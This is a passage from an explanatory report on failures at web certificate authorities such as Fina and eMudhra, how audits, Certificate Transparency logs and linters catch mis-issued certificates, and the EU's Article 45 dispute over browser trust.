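The assessors missed the problem, though they had some excuse. Fina said it had based the clause on a section of the ETSI standard that provides for test certificates, so an assessor who compared the two documents might have found nothing wrong. But an assessor who asked to see a few of the resulting certificates would have found the fictional company "TEST D.D." and an address belonging to someone else. The revocation records also contained a clue, since Fina had revoked three of the certificates within five minutes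 on 6 November 2024. Its staff apparently weren't alarmed, because they issued another in March 2025.

The rest of Fina's record was worse. A participant called Wayne searched a public database and listed Fina certificates for private network addresses, for names without a domain ending and for names containing spaces. One name with a forbidden character appears to belong to the ministry whose website lists Fina as an authorised issuer. Fina had not been running any of the free software that checks for such errors. It said its CA program could not supply certificates in the form it thought the rules required, and it planned to wait for a new system in 2026. After other participants pressed it, Fina had a checking program working by 12 December.

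The incident report also shows that the label CCADB requires for who found a failure does not always identify who found it. miroslav.perincic marked the source as "Self Reported", although, according to the report's first sentence, Microsoft told Fina about the certificates.

### What the Croatian supervisor did

Fina told the Croatian supervisory body about the incident on 4 September 2025. The supervisor asked for more information and accepted Fina's proposed remedies on 16 September, but demanded a full new assessment as soon as possible by a firm that had never audited Fina. This was a better response than people who worry about governments judging themselves would expect. Mozilla's procedure after WoSign's failure was no stricter about changing the auditor.

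Fina received the assessors' report on 10 February 2026, almost five months after the supervisor asked for it. Fina had to choose the auditor under public procurement law, whereas a private CA could have hired one in days. Some of the auditors Fina approached were also fully booked. It signed with TAYLLORCOX, a private firm in Prague, in December 2025, and the assessors visited in January.

Fina sent the detailed report to the supervisor and told Microsoft where to find the public attestation letter. Only Fina and the supervisor are sure to have seen any explanation of why the previous assessors missed the clause. Fina also left questions from Ben Wilson of Mozilla unanswered for weeks. Mozilla had no way to compel answers, because Firefox had never trusted Fina's certificates.

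### Orders that a CA cannot refuse

Private CAs have made most of these mistakes too. Fina wrongly issued test certificates, as Symantec did, and ANSSI and CNNIC lost control of intermediate certificates, as TurkTrust did. Certinomis, a subsidiary of France's state-owned post office, issued an unauthorised certificate for test.com in 2018, and SSLMate reports that the search that followed led Mozilla to drop the CA. Carelessness and poor supervision explain all of these cases, and better audits could reduce both.

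A government can also order a false certificate. Suppose an interior ministry tells a CA to sign a certificate for a foreign webmail service, so that the police can read a suspect's messages, and forbids the staff to mention it. The managers approve the order, two people unlock the signing key, and the log records everything correctly. An auditor who sampled the certificate would notice that nobody had checked who controlled the domain. But the managers would leave it off the list of certificates they gave the auditor, and even if the auditor found it, the law might forbid reporting it. The audit opinion would then mislead readers outside the government.

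No certificate in this section is known to have been issued under such an order, though customers of ANSSI and CNNIC did use their certificates to read other people's traffic. Governments still have a motive for such orders. In 2019, Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government root certificate so that the state could inspect their connections, and browser makers blocked it. Kazakhstan had to ask its citizens to install the root because browsers didn't already trust it. A government whose CA browsers already trust would not need to ask.

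State ownership matters less than the law a CA operates under, because a government can also secretly order a private CA to issue a certificate. Public logs can partly provide the evidence that an audit cannot. Chrome accepts a new certificate only if it carries timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, so a CA that obeyed the order would have to log the certificate publicly or issue one that Chrome rejects. Windows programs that don't require the timestamps lack this protection. Microsoft (2025) began distributing a list of trusted logs with Windows in June 2025. The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-15 Minutes of the Forum* (2025) record a CA asking whether Microsoft's policy on logs would be ready before it made logging mandatory.

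The threat of removal from a root program is also weaker against government CAs, because they often serve public websites. Chrome delayed its block of Camerfirma because of customers like these. Dropping a state's own CA may cut citizens off from tax returns or health records, and the state can use that risk to argue for delay.

### Equivalent audits and domain limits

Root programs have made two kinds of special rule for governments, one of which allows a different audit. The Baseline Requirements let a government CA use its state's internal audit scheme if the scheme covers everything in WebTrust or ETSI, or uses comparable criteria that are publicly available. This spares a state from hiring foreign accountants to inspect its secure premises, but the auditor and the CA then both work for the state.

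Microsoft's limits on what a government CA may sign depend on how the CA is audited. If the CA passes an ordinary WebTrust or ETSI audit, Microsoft treats it like a company's CA. Microsoft restricts government CAs to government domains and their own country only when it has accepted another audit as equivalent.

It is sensible to place less trust in government CAs that provide weaker evidence. Many states choose the ordinary audit. In its *Qualifying Attestation Letter* (2020), the Prague firm TAYLLORCOX reported to Microsoft on Slovenia's state CA much as it would have on a company. Microsoft has also continued to admit state roots, including one from the Spanish government's FNMT in June 2025.

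Domain limits would have prevented the known harm to Google in the French, Indian and Chinese cases, because none of those CAs had any reason to sign for google.com. They would have helped less with Fina, whose bad certificates included made-up names ending in .hr. A limit on domain names also doesn't restrict IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1, which need a separate limit.

The limits also don't protect a country's own websites from its government. The French government could still use a root confined to .fr to impersonate a French newspaper, though not an American webmail service. Whether that matters depends on the country, but a browser maker that applies one policy to every country can hardly say so in public.

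### Article 45: when the law tells browsers whom to recognise

All these rules rely on browser makers being able to refuse a CA, a freedom the European Union has restricted. Its eIDAS regulation covers qualified website certificates, which name the company behind the site. The 2014 version left browser makers free to ignore these certificates, and few websites bought them. Article 45 of the revised regulation, in force since May 2024, requires browser makers to recognise them and to display the owner's identity in a user-friendly way.

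The European Commission argued that people should be able to see who runs a website before they pay or hand over personal details. Browsers had stopped displaying company names prominently for Extended Validation certificates in 2019, so a website gained little from proving its identity. Another argument was that a handful of mostly American companies decided which European CAs to trust, and could overrule the supervisors legally required to check them.

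Mozilla campaigned against the article, and in November 2023 several hundred security researchers signed an open letter opposing the draft text. They objected that browsers would have to accept a CA approved by any member state for all users, including those in other member states who had no say over its supervision. A government could then order the CA to issue a certificate for interception. They also objected that the text barred browsers from adding their own security requirements, which might have included public logging.

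Fina shows why they worried, because it was an approved provider under EU law while it was issuing certificates for other companies' addresses. A participant in Fina's Bugzilla entry described it as the kind of CA that the EU had wanted to force on browsers. Mozilla's refusal to accept Fina because of that approval alone protected Firefox users, whereas Windows users had to rely on Fina's own statements about the keys.

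The final text partly addressed the critics' objections. Browser makers remain free to choose how they secure connections and authenticate domains, according to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty. Article 45a lets them take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach. They must report this to the Commission, the supervisor and the CA. The supervisor then investigates, and if it leaves the certificates' qualified status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

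The remaining danger depends on how browsers use the qualified certificate. If a browser uses it to encrypt the connection, the browser has to trust the state-approved CA as fully as any other, and a false certificate allows interception. ETSI has also specified a design with two certificates, in which an ordinary CA that the browser has chosen vouches for the domain and secures the connection, while the qualified certificate only supplies the company's name. A dishonest state-approved CA could then put a false name on a site but could not read anyone's messages. This design mostly answers the critics' strongest objection if browsers are allowed to use it, and the recital suggests that they are.

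The objection to the supervisor's role still stands. Browser makers have usually dropped CAs for a pattern of poor conduct, as with Camerfirma and Entrust, and that may not count as a security breach under Article 45a. A supervisor could reasonably find that a CA still met the ETSI standard, as Camerfirma's assessors did in 2021, and ask browser makers to resume displaying the names it certifies.

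Certification under the new Article 45 has begun. TAYLLORCOX (2025) certified Slovenia's state trust service against it on 23 December 2025, with a certificate valid until December 2027. Issuing certificates is proving harder. At the CA/Browser Forum's Warsaw meeting in October 2025, Andrea Rock of the French cybersecurity agency described the difficulty of issuing qualified certificates automatically. Chrome said at the same meeting that it would enforce a maximum lifetime of 200 days from March 2026, so websites that secure their connections with qualified certificates have to renew them about twice a year.

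## eMudhra: weak signing keys through two audit cycles

India's Controller of Certifying Authorities, which had approved the National Informatics Centre, also licenses eMudhra, a private company in Bengaluru. eMudhra sold website certificates around the world under the name emSign, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla trusted its roots. In October 2026, a researcher showed that eight of its intermediate CAs had private keys that were numbers below 256, including one whose key was 4.

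eMudhra had created the keys in April 2025, and according to iTnews they had passed through two WebTrust audit cycles since then. DigiNotar's intruder deleted records, and WoSign falsified them. At eMudhra, nobody is known to have hidden anything, and the evidence of the fault was in public certificates the whole time.

### How a sound key became the number 4

On 30 April 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony and created 24 intermediate CAs, 16 of them for new sites in the United States and Europe that were not ready. The company felt it could not wait, because a root program's new rules on intermediates took effect on 15 June and it wanted Sectigo to cross-sign the new CAs before then. Sectigo would certify the same keys under its own root, so that software without eMudhra's root would accept them too. eMudhra therefore generated the keys at its existing audited data centre and planned to move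 them later.

*eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) and iTnews both summarise the report that eMudhra published on 10 November 2026.

1. eMudhra generated the 16 key pairs correctly in HSMs made by Utimaco. Eight were elliptic-curve keys and eight were RSA keys, an older type.
2. The new sites were to use HSMs from another maker, Crypto4A. eMudhra's staff wrote a Python script that would take each private key out of one HSM in encrypted form and decrypt it at the other end.
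3. They rehearsed the move that day. For the rehearsal, they switched off the Utimaco device's FIPS-approved mode, a setting that restricts an HSM to operations approved under an American government standard.
4. The script read each decrypted key into the memory of the attached computer and used that value to create a new key in the HSM. For the elliptic-curve keys, one line of the script kept only the first byte of the value.
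5. The HSM now held two keys for each of those eight CAs, the original and a damaged copy, with almost identical labels. When staff prepared the certificates, they picked the copies.

The damaged keys still produced valid signatures. A signature made with the private key 4 verifies against the public key derived from 4, so nothing technical prevented eMudhra's root or Sectigo's from certifying the keys.

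### Why anyone could recover the keys

An elliptic-curve private key is a whole number, *d*. The owner calculates the public key, a point *Q* on a curve, by adding a published point, *G*, to itself *d* times, so *Q* = *dG*. Shortcuts make this quick even when *d* is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to get from *Q* back to *d* if *d* is large and random. On the curve eMudhra used, *d* can have up to 116 digits, and the best general attack takes about 2^192 steps, a 58-digit number.

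If *d* is below 256, an attacker can find it by calculating *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on, and comparing each with the *Q* in the certificate. Zero is not a valid key, so there are at most 255 values to try. The attacker would find the key 4 on the fourth attempt.

Business Today's *What caused the eMudhra security key crisis* lists all eight values: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. They are spread across the range much as the first bytes of eight good random numbers would be, which fits eMudhra's claim that the original keys were sound. India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, blamed insufficient randomness, but if eMudhra is right, the keys were random enough when generated and the script then discarded most of that randomness.

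Reading the certificates would not have revealed the problem, because the coordinates of 4*G* look as random as any others. But someone could have listed the 255 public keys once and searched every CA certificate for them.

### The warning in June 2025

eMudhra had a chance to find the fault within six weeks. On 29 May 2025, it published lists of revoked certificates for six of the new intermediates, and the signatures were invalid. Sectigo emailed a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's mail filter quarantined it. Sectigo wrote again two days later, and eMudhra replaced the lists on 6 June.

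In Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025), the company explains that staff produced the lists by hand and used the wrong keys, which came from the right system but "did not match the exact keys expected". These were probably the sound original keys, whose public halves were not in the certificates. The corrected lists were valid for the certificates, so eMudhra must have signed them with the weak keys. Apar Gupta of India's Internet Freedom Foundation makes the same point in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight* and calls it negligence.

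eMudhra then added an automatic check that each new list matched its certificate. This was a reasonable remedy for the fault it thought it had, but a list signed with the key 4 would pass. Nobody in the Bugzilla entry asked why there was a second set of keys, and Mozilla closed it in July. Sectigo, which had vouched for the same keys and found the bad signatures, doesn't seem to have asked either.

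An earlier Mozilla Bugzilla entry, also titled *eMudhra* (2025), concerned the same 24 intermediates. eMudhra had disclosed them to CCADB two days late because the second person who had to check the paperwork took longer than planned. A reviewer complained that eMudhra had promised after a similar incident to prevent such delays and had failed to do so. So the new CAs had been through a second person's review, and both of eMudhra's public incident reports that spring were about them.

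### Discovery and distrust

On 17 October 2026, a security researcher known as Wayne checked the certificates in CCADB and found the eight keys. He signed the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each key, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). He could thus prove he had the keys without having to forge a certificate. He sent the result to eMudhra and the four main root programs.

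The root programs responded much faster than in any of the earlier cases. Mozilla got the report at 20:06 UTC, according to Root.cz. It blocked the certificates in Firefox in under three hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm*. Chrome blocked them the same day. eMudhra revoked them within 14 hours, whereas DigiNotar had kept quiet for 41 days. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, the day Mozilla made the incident public.

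Mozilla and Google also decided to remove the root that had signed the intermediates, mainly to protect software that doesn't check for revoked intermediates. As a result, about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. On 22 October, eMudhra's board decided to leave the global website certificate business, which the company said brought in about 1% of its revenue.

eMudhra had assured Mozilla on 19 October that its RSA keys were unaffected, because its reading of the code suggested that they had taken a different path. On 7 November, it revoked the eight RSA intermediates as well. The script had not shortened those keys, but their secret values had sat in the ordinary memory of the ceremony computer. The company could not show that it had followed its own rules for moving keys into and out of HSMs.

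This was serious in itself because the RSA intermediates were in use. Mahadik reports that one of them had issued 130 certificates, including some for universities and a county. The real transfer took place in July 2025 and did not involve the faulty line, but the standard import method had failed and eMudhra's staff had improvised another. A test like Wayne's could not show whether someone had copied an RSA key from the computer's memory, because copying leaves no trace in the key.

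Google and Mozilla planned to keep trusting eMudhra's older certificates until they expired, but iTnews reports that Microsoft chose to remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots from 16 November. It also reports that, according to eMudhra, Apple would stop trusting all eMudhra certificates on 30 November.

### Whether anyone used the keys

There are no confirmed attacks. Google found no certificates from the six website intermediates in the Certificate Transparency logs before it blocked them, according to The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026). The other two intermediates were for signing software, which those logs don't cover. eMudhra says that seven of the eight intermediates were never used and the eighth issued nothing, according to Mint's *eMudhra appoints KPMG as independent external reviewer after security incident* (2026).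 It must mean that they issued no certificates, since six of them had signed revocation lists.

For people using the main browsers, the empty logs are good evidence, because those browsers would have rejected an unlogged forgery.

Some other software, such as the command-line tool curl, accepts certificates without proof of logging. Suppose a developer's computer runs a nightly script that downloads updates with curl, and an attacker controls the network it uses. The attacker makes a certificate for the update site and signs it with the key 4. curl accepts the certificate because it chains to a root on curl's list. The forgery never appears in a log, and it may leave no trace unless somebody recorded the traffic.

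curl on Apple's computers went on accepting the compromised chain after Apple had blocked it elsewhere, as iTnews confirmed in *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers*. It read a separate file of trusted roots and did not check for revocation. Cloudflare found no sign of an attack on its own services, but it warned customers that a browser passing the test did not prove their other software was safe.

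The advisory accompanying the disclosure, quoted in Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*, acknowledges uncertainty about whether attackers targeted such software. India's IT ministry was more confident, describing the effect on Indian websites and applications as "very limited and for a very short interval". Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Indian firm's key-making error leaves holes* found it unclear how the ministry knew this. It remains unclear, given that the keys had been guessable for almost 18 months.

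### What an auditor sees at a key ceremony

Before a key ceremony, the CA writes a script that lists each step and who will carry it out. Several people in trusted roles then meet in a secure room, start up the HSM and generate the key, and each step goes into a log. An auditor who attends can confirm that the right people were there, that they used the device named in the script and that they followed the steps, but can't see the private key inside the HSM.

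Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA generating a root key must have a qualified auditor watch the ceremony or must record it on video. In either case, the auditor must then report on whether the CA followed its script and protected the key. For an intermediate that the root's owner runs itself, the rules only recommend a script and a witness or video, and do not mention a report. eMudhra ran both the root and the intermediates, so on this reading it could hold the ceremony for the intermediates without an auditor.

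However, the strict rule also covers an intermediate whose operator is unrelated to the root's owner. eMudhra was unrelated to Sectigo, so once Sectigo had cross-signed the keys, the strict rule arguably required an auditor's report on the ceremony. Neither iTnews nor Mahadik mentions an auditor at the ceremony.

An auditor in the room might not have caught the error by watching staff run a script on an isolated computer, since an accountant could reasonably miss one bad line of Python. But he could have recorded the fingerprint (a short digest) of each public key when the HSM generated it, and compared it with the fingerprint of the key in the finished certificate. This check takes a few minutes and no mathematics, and the two fingerprints would have differed for the eight weak keys.

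### Missed or not asked

eMudhra's report concedes that nobody at the ceremony tested the strength of the keys or compared the certified key with the one generated, and says that either check would have exposed the fault. It adds that the Baseline Requirements do not require such a check.

The requirements don't seem to call for a strength test of a CA's own keys. A CA must reject customers' keys of a kind known to be weak, but it doesn't have to test its own keys in the same way. The validity check recommended for elliptic-curve keys establishes only that the public key is a proper point on the curve, which 4*G* is. An auditor who checked eMudhra against these rules alone would have had no reason to try 255 values, so the missing strength test belongs under "not asked".

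The rest of the failure is better described as missed by the auditors. WebTrust auditors also work from CPA Canada's broader criteria, which cover how a CA generates, protects and moves its keys. eMudhra used a home-made tool for the move, turned off a security setting, and left two nearly identical keys in one device. Even without a rule about numbers below 256, an auditor could have asked how eMudhra knew it had certified the right key. eMudhra has also admitted that it can't show it followed its own rules for the RSA keys, and a WebTrust auditor should have tested whether it did.

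The auditor also can't blame an unlucky sample, as CrossCert's auditor could, because an audit has to cover every intermediate and a CA holds few key ceremonies in a year. The Bugzilla entry about the wrong keys was public too, and it concerned six of the eight CAs.

The judgement could change if eMudhra left the rehearsal out of the records it gave the auditor. Even then, comparing fingerprints would have worked if the log contained the original ones. eMudhra hired KPMG to review the incident, and KPMG expected to finish by 4 December 2026. Gupta also wants an account from the Controller of Certifying Authorities, because the Controller receives eMudhra's audit reports every year. The government says the Controller regulates only eMudhra's domestic signature services, which the incident did not affect.

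Of the two checks that eMudhra skipped, comparing the key in the certificate with the key from the ceremony is more useful. A strength test finds only the weaknesses its designer thought of. A script that kept the first 20 bytes of each key instead of one would have produced keys that passed a search of values up to 255 but were still far too weak. The comparison would catch any change between the ceremony and the certificate, including a deliberate swap by an employee. It would not catch an HSM that generated bad keys, so the strength test is still worth running.

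## Who finds wrongly issued certificates

Wayne found eMudhra's weak keys in certificates that anyone could download. Google, GitHub, Andrew Ayer and a Gmail user in Iran exposed other failures, while auditors exposed very few. But these cases became famous partly because outsiders made them public, so counts that also include little-known incidents are a better guide to who finds which failures.

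### 379 incidents up to 2019

Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 entries in Mozilla's Bugzilla and kept the 348 that gave enough evidence of a CA's failure. They added 31 incidents from browser makers' security blogs, CAs' own disclosures and other sources. For each incident they recorded the type, the cause, and whether the CA had reported it without outside prompting.

CAs had reported 67 of the 379 themselves, or 18%. The share varied a lot with the type of failure.

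| Type of incident | Total | Reported by the CA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the Baseline Requirements | 146 | 34 |
| Faulty revocation lists or status servers | 39 | 6 |
| Wrong, misleading, late or missing audit reports | 25 | 1 |
| Undisclosed intermediates | 19 | 4 |
| Possible rogue certificates, which let someone impersonate a website | 18 | 5 |
| Confirmed rogue certificates | 12 | 0 |
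| Break-ins at a CA or one of its partners | 11 | 3 |
| All other types | 109 | 14 |

CAs reported almost a quarter of the cases of faulty certificate fields but none of the confirmed rogue certificates. Sometimes the CA did not know about the problem, but in 52 incidents it had knowingly put its business ahead of the rules, and CAs reported only five of those.

These figures don't show how many incidents auditors found, because the researchers recorded only whether the CA had reported an incident. The other 312 include any raised by browser makers, volunteers or auditors. The 25 incidents about audit reports involve problems with the reports themselves, such as a CA not submitting one, rather than problems that auditors discovered. In seven incidents, the researchers considered an auditor the main offender. One of the rarer causes they list is that the bad certificates weren't in the sample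 the CA had given its auditors.

The data have other limits. Nearly all of them come from one tracker, and they stop in February 2019. Each entry counts once, whether it concerned one certificate or thousands. The totals also depend on how willing CAs were to report their own failures. DigiCert's roots had the most incidents, 60, but also the most self-reports, 22. Of the 77 root CAs and auditors in the data, 59 had never reported a failure of their own. If those 59 had found problems as often as the others did, tens of incidents would be missing. Self-reporting did not guarantee good conduct either, since Entrust had reported six of its eight incidents and Chrome dropped it five years later.

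*PKI Incident Reporting Trends* (Abbott, Blasio and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to December 2021 and 597 Bugzilla reports, again focusing mainly on types and causes.

### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that exposed Symantec's test certificates, lets outsiders check certificates they have never been sent. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) describes most of the process.

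1. **Submission.** The CA prepares a precertificate, a version of the certificate that browsers won't accept, and sends it to several logs.
2. **Signed promise.** Each log returns a signed timestamp for the CA to copy into the final certificate, as WoSign did. The timestamp is the operator's promise to add the entry within a set time.
3. **Hash tree.** The log computes a digest, or hash, of the entry. It then hashes that together with a neighbouring hash, and continues upwards until a single root hash covers the whole log. The operator signs and publishes the root hash.
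4. **Browser enforcement.** Chrome checks the timestamps and rejects the certificate if they are missing or invalid.
5. **Monitoring.** Anyone can download the new entries and look for certificates that should not exist.

Tampering is detectable because changing or deleting an old entry in the tree would change every hash above it, including the root hash. In a log of eight entries, someone who knows the root hash needs only three other hashes to confirm that a certificate is there. For a billion entries, the number is about 30. A similar calculation shows whether today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. DigiNotar's intruder could delete records because they were on DigiNotar's own servers. If an entry were deleted from a public log, the operator could not reconcile the new root hash with the old one, and anyone who had kept the old one and checked would notice.

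CAs had little reason to log certificates at first, because the logs reveal their customers and the customers' domain names. Google announced in October 2016 that Chrome would enforce logging a year later, then postponed this to April 2018. The largest CAs sharply increased their logging in the last few weeks before the deadline.

Scheitle and colleagues also found 16 certificates from four CAs with invalid timestamps. In 12 GlobalSign certificates, the order of the names had changed between the precertificate and the final version. At NetLock, a Hungarian CA, the two versions had entirely different names. All four CAs learned of the errors from the researchers, who could prove some of them only by comparing both versions. Let's Encrypt then began to log its final certificates as well.

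Logging the final version is still not compulsory. Under Chrome's current policy, as IdenTrust (2026) quotes it, CAs "SHOULD" log final certificates within 24 hours. In February 2026, IdenTrust reported that it had failed to log some test certificates, contrary to its own published practice.

### Programs that check certificates against the rules

A linter is a program that checks each field of a certificate against written rules. It can flag a missing field, a forbidden character or a lifetime that is too long. It can check every certificate a CA has issued, whereas an auditor may read 25. Serrano and colleagues name ZLint, CABLint and X509Lint as free linters.

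They also summarise two large-scale studies that used such checks. Kumar and colleagues, who developed ZLint, found that mis-issuance had fallen abruptly, but that some small CAs had issued faulty certificates at an alarming rate from the start. Gasser and colleagues looked for misconfigured certificates in the logs and in internet scans, and found a lower rate in the logs than in the scans, possibly because logging was still voluntary for most certificates and the logs may have held more from careful CAs.

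Both studies show that outsiders can assess a whole industry without anyone's permission. They also help explain why CAs reported their own faulty fields more often than most other failures. Serrano and colleagues think the logs and linters made these faults easy to find, and that CAs wanted to find them before researchers did. It also helped that browser makers seldom punished a CA for an occasional faulty field.

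A linter checks only the rules written into it. Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, found several CAs whose linters were running but failed to flag a certificate that broke the Baseline Requirements. A linter can confirm that the company name is present and correctly formatted, but not that the company exists. It also can't check a promise that only one CA has made. In a 2026 entry in Mozilla Bugzilla about the Greek CA HARICA, a reviewer proposed custom checks that would compare the promises in the CA's practice statement, the configuration of its systems, and the contents of its certificates.

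### The 141 reports of early 2026

Wilson used AI to help analyse 141 incident reports, 76 open and 65 resolved. He concluded that most of the trouble now came from badly designed automation, not manual mistakes. In many cases, a CA's published records did not match what its systems were doing. He did not count who found each incident, but the full list he posted, with Mozilla's labels, gives some indication (Wilson 2026).

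Mozilla labelled 35 of the 141 reports "audit-finding" and 18 as some kind of mis-issuance. No report had both labels, and none of the 35 titles describes a mis-issued certificate. CCADB's *Incidents* (2023) requires a CA to open a new report for an audit finding only if no earlier incident report covers it, so most of the 35 are probably catches in the strict sense.

The auditors found problems with, for example, firewall rules, malware protection, backup tests and staff management, as well as a missed vulnerability scan. At SwissSign, they found a problem with updates to the linting software. That finding is useful because Camerfirma's checker had missed a fault when it was out of date. They also found a problem with how SwissSign reviewed its key generation. Auditors of the Taiwanese CA Chunghwa Telecom and the Chinese CA iTrusChina both noticed that records of domain checks did not state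 which version of the Baseline Requirements applied. None of these problems could be found by searching logs or running a linter.

However, the count of 35 overstates the auditors' output, because CAs now tend to file each finding separately. The reports came from only five CAs and apparently seven audits. SwissSign alone filed 14. Chunghwa Telecom filed four for its findings and four more for reporting them late.

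Dates in the list suggest that outsiders check many CAs for the same fault at around the same time. Between 5 and 11 December 2025, ten CAs reported that they had published CA certificates in the wrong file format. Between 18 and 21 December, 11 CAs reported that the addresses of their revocation lists in CCADB were wrong or missing. In January, three CAs reported within three days that they had issued certificates for keys already known to be compromised. On 9 February, somebody opened eight entries about missing contact details within 43 seconds.

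These 32 reports, nearly a quarter of the total, probably came from a few people or root programs who looked for one fault at every CA. Some of these CAs also filed separate reports admitting that they had answered an outsider's complaint late, which supports this explanation. An auditor instead examines many controls at one CA.

Mozilla's earlier counts make the change in the mix look dramatic. The first two rows below come from Mozilla (2024) and from Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*.

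| Reports covered | Total | Mis-issuance | Audit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open between October 2023 and 1 February 2024 | 79 | 43 | 7 |
| Open between January and 20 May 2024 | 136 | At least 61 | At most 6 |
| Reviewed for January and February 2026 | 141 | 18 | 35 |

Some of this is real, or at least other people saw it too. Of the 75 incidents that Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, presented to the CA/Browser Forum in March, 19 were audit findings, the largest category. But seven findings in early 2024 and seven audits in early 2026 may represent about as much auditing. The 2024 numbers were also unusual because Entrust and others were then reporting a series of faulty certificates.

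Any count from this tracker may also miss the worst security problems, because Mozilla requires CAs to file serious vulnerabilities and security incidents as restricted entries. Wilson confirmed that his review covered only the ordinary compliance entries.

### Who found them

The closest thing to a recent count of who finds incidents comes from a dashboard covering 1,690 Bugzilla incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programs found 52% of them, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, the blog post announcing the dashboard. CAs, researchers, automated tools and auditors together found at most 48%. The 52% figure comes from people promoting the project, and finders are hard to classify, as Fina's misleading "Self Reported" label showed.

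Five reports from 2026 illustrate both the pattern and the difficulty. They are ones whose text identifies the finder, not a random sample.

- SECOM (2026), a Japanese CA, learned from an email from Chrome's root program that it had set up intermediates without the required notice and approval.
- Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, learned from Chrome that one of its hierarchies broke Chrome's policy, and then found another affected CA itself.
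- ANF AC, also Spanish, failed to report three audit findings on time because it had wrongly decided that it didn't need to report them. Chrome raised this in a comment in Mozilla's tracker.
- IdenTrust reported its unlogged test certificates itself.
- Let's Encrypt labelled a missing statement in its policy documents "Self Reported". The same line in Mozilla's tracker mentions a filing by Google Trust Services, another CA, which may have prompted it.

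Chrome therefore found three of the five, which is consistent with 52% but is weak evidence for it. None of the three involved a certificate held by the wrong party. Chrome's staff were enforcing Chrome's own rules and the reporting deadlines, which few other people would have reason to do. If the dashboard includes many incidents of this kind, the 52% figure is a better measure of who enforces those requirements than of who would notice a certificate issued to an impostor.

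ANF AC's case also shows why crediting one finder is misleading. The auditor found the three faults, and the browser maker noticed that the CA had not told anyone on time.

### What the logs cannot reveal

Google found the French, Indian and Chinese certificates partly because it is a large company that watches its own domains. Smaller websites may have nobody watching. A monitor can alert the owner to a new certificate, but only the owner knows whether she ordered it. Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 remained valid for months even though they were in the logs.

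Attackers can read the logs too. According to Unmitigated Risk's discussion of Fina, they could search for small CAs with a history of errors and concentrate on those. When Scheitle and colleagues put certificates for decoy sites into the logs, scanners began probing the sites' domain names within minutes.

A certificate can also look entirely normal and still be wrong because nobody properly checked the applicant. In 2024, Rowley, in *DigiCert*, reported such a fault after an outsider's complaint. DigiCert asked applicants to prove control of a domain by creating a DNS record, an entry in the internet's directory of names, that contained a random value. For some records, the value needed an underscore at the beginning, and DigiCert had left it out. Some websites let their users create subdomains, and without the underscore, a user might be able to create the requested name and pass the check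 for the whole site. According to BTW Media's *DigiCert's revocation deadline turned certificate validation into an uptime accountability test*, DigiCert revoked 83,267 certificates, and took five days when the rules allowed 24 hours.

Outsiders can sometimes test these checks indirectly. For *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)*, Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024) collected about 4.6 million certificates from the logs over two weeks in June 2024. As each certificate appeared, they checked it against the domain's CAA records, which list the CAs the owner permits. They found that GoDaddy had been reading the entry for wildcard certificates, which cover all the names under a domain, and ignoring the entry for ordinary ones, so it considered itself authorised to issue certificates that the owner had ruled out. GoDaddy confirmed the failure.

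They had to look up the DNS records immediately because there is no reliable way to do it later. DNS records normally have no signature or validity dates. A CA keeps a copy of what it saw, but the copy can't prove that the CA saw it, so an auditor who examines the file a year later can't reliably check what the records said.

The logs also don't reveal stolen keys, because the logged certificate is correct and was issued to the right owner. *Private Key Leaks* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) reports that people leaked close to 430,000 unencrypted private keys on GitHub in 2025. The researchers matched leaked keys to logged certificates to find out which websites they belonged to, but this was possible only after the keys had been found elsewhere. For 20% of the certificates that were still valid, the key had been exposed for more than two years. The researchers sent thousands of emails and had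 considerable trouble reaching the owners.

An attacker who stole a CA's key could also sign certificates without logging them, so they would not appear in the logs. eMudhra's weak keys posed this danger to users of programs such as curl.

### Whether audits are blunt tools

Unmitigated Risk makes the usual criticism of these audits, that the auditors are usually accountants rather than security specialists and check only small samples of evidence from a client who pays them. The counts support this criticism for finding bad certificates, since none of the 35 audit findings in the 2026 list was a mis-issued certificate. Outsiders, by contrast, can use linters and logs to check every certificate all year round.

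These counts are weaker evidence of poor auditing than they seem, because they record who found each fault first. Suppose that visible faults arise evenly through the year, and that outsiders find half of the remaining ones each month. An auditor who arrived on the last day of the year and missed nothing would be first to find only about 12% of the faults, or 6% if the audit came a month later. We should therefore expect a low share of discoveries even from excellent auditors, but a low share also means that an annual audit adds little protection against faults that anyone can see.

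Bugzilla also underrepresents faults that outsiders can't see. Thousands of people could notice a wrong field in a certificate, but only the CA, its auditor or an intruder is likely to know about a bad firewall rule. If none of them reports the fault, it never enters Bugzilla. Any share calculated from Bugzilla therefore overstates outsiders' role in finding CA failures overall.

Selection effects don't excuse all of the auditors' misses. Auditors had, or could have requested, access to DigiNotar's network, CrossCert's telephone records and eMudhra's key ceremony log, and in each case they probably missed a fault that no outsider could have seen. People most need auditors to find faults of this kind. However, we know about these misses because something later went badly wrong, and nobody has a full list of the weak networks and careless ceremonies that auditors did correct. The 2026 findings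 are a small part of that list, and they suggest that auditors do notice missing scans and unreviewed firewall rules.

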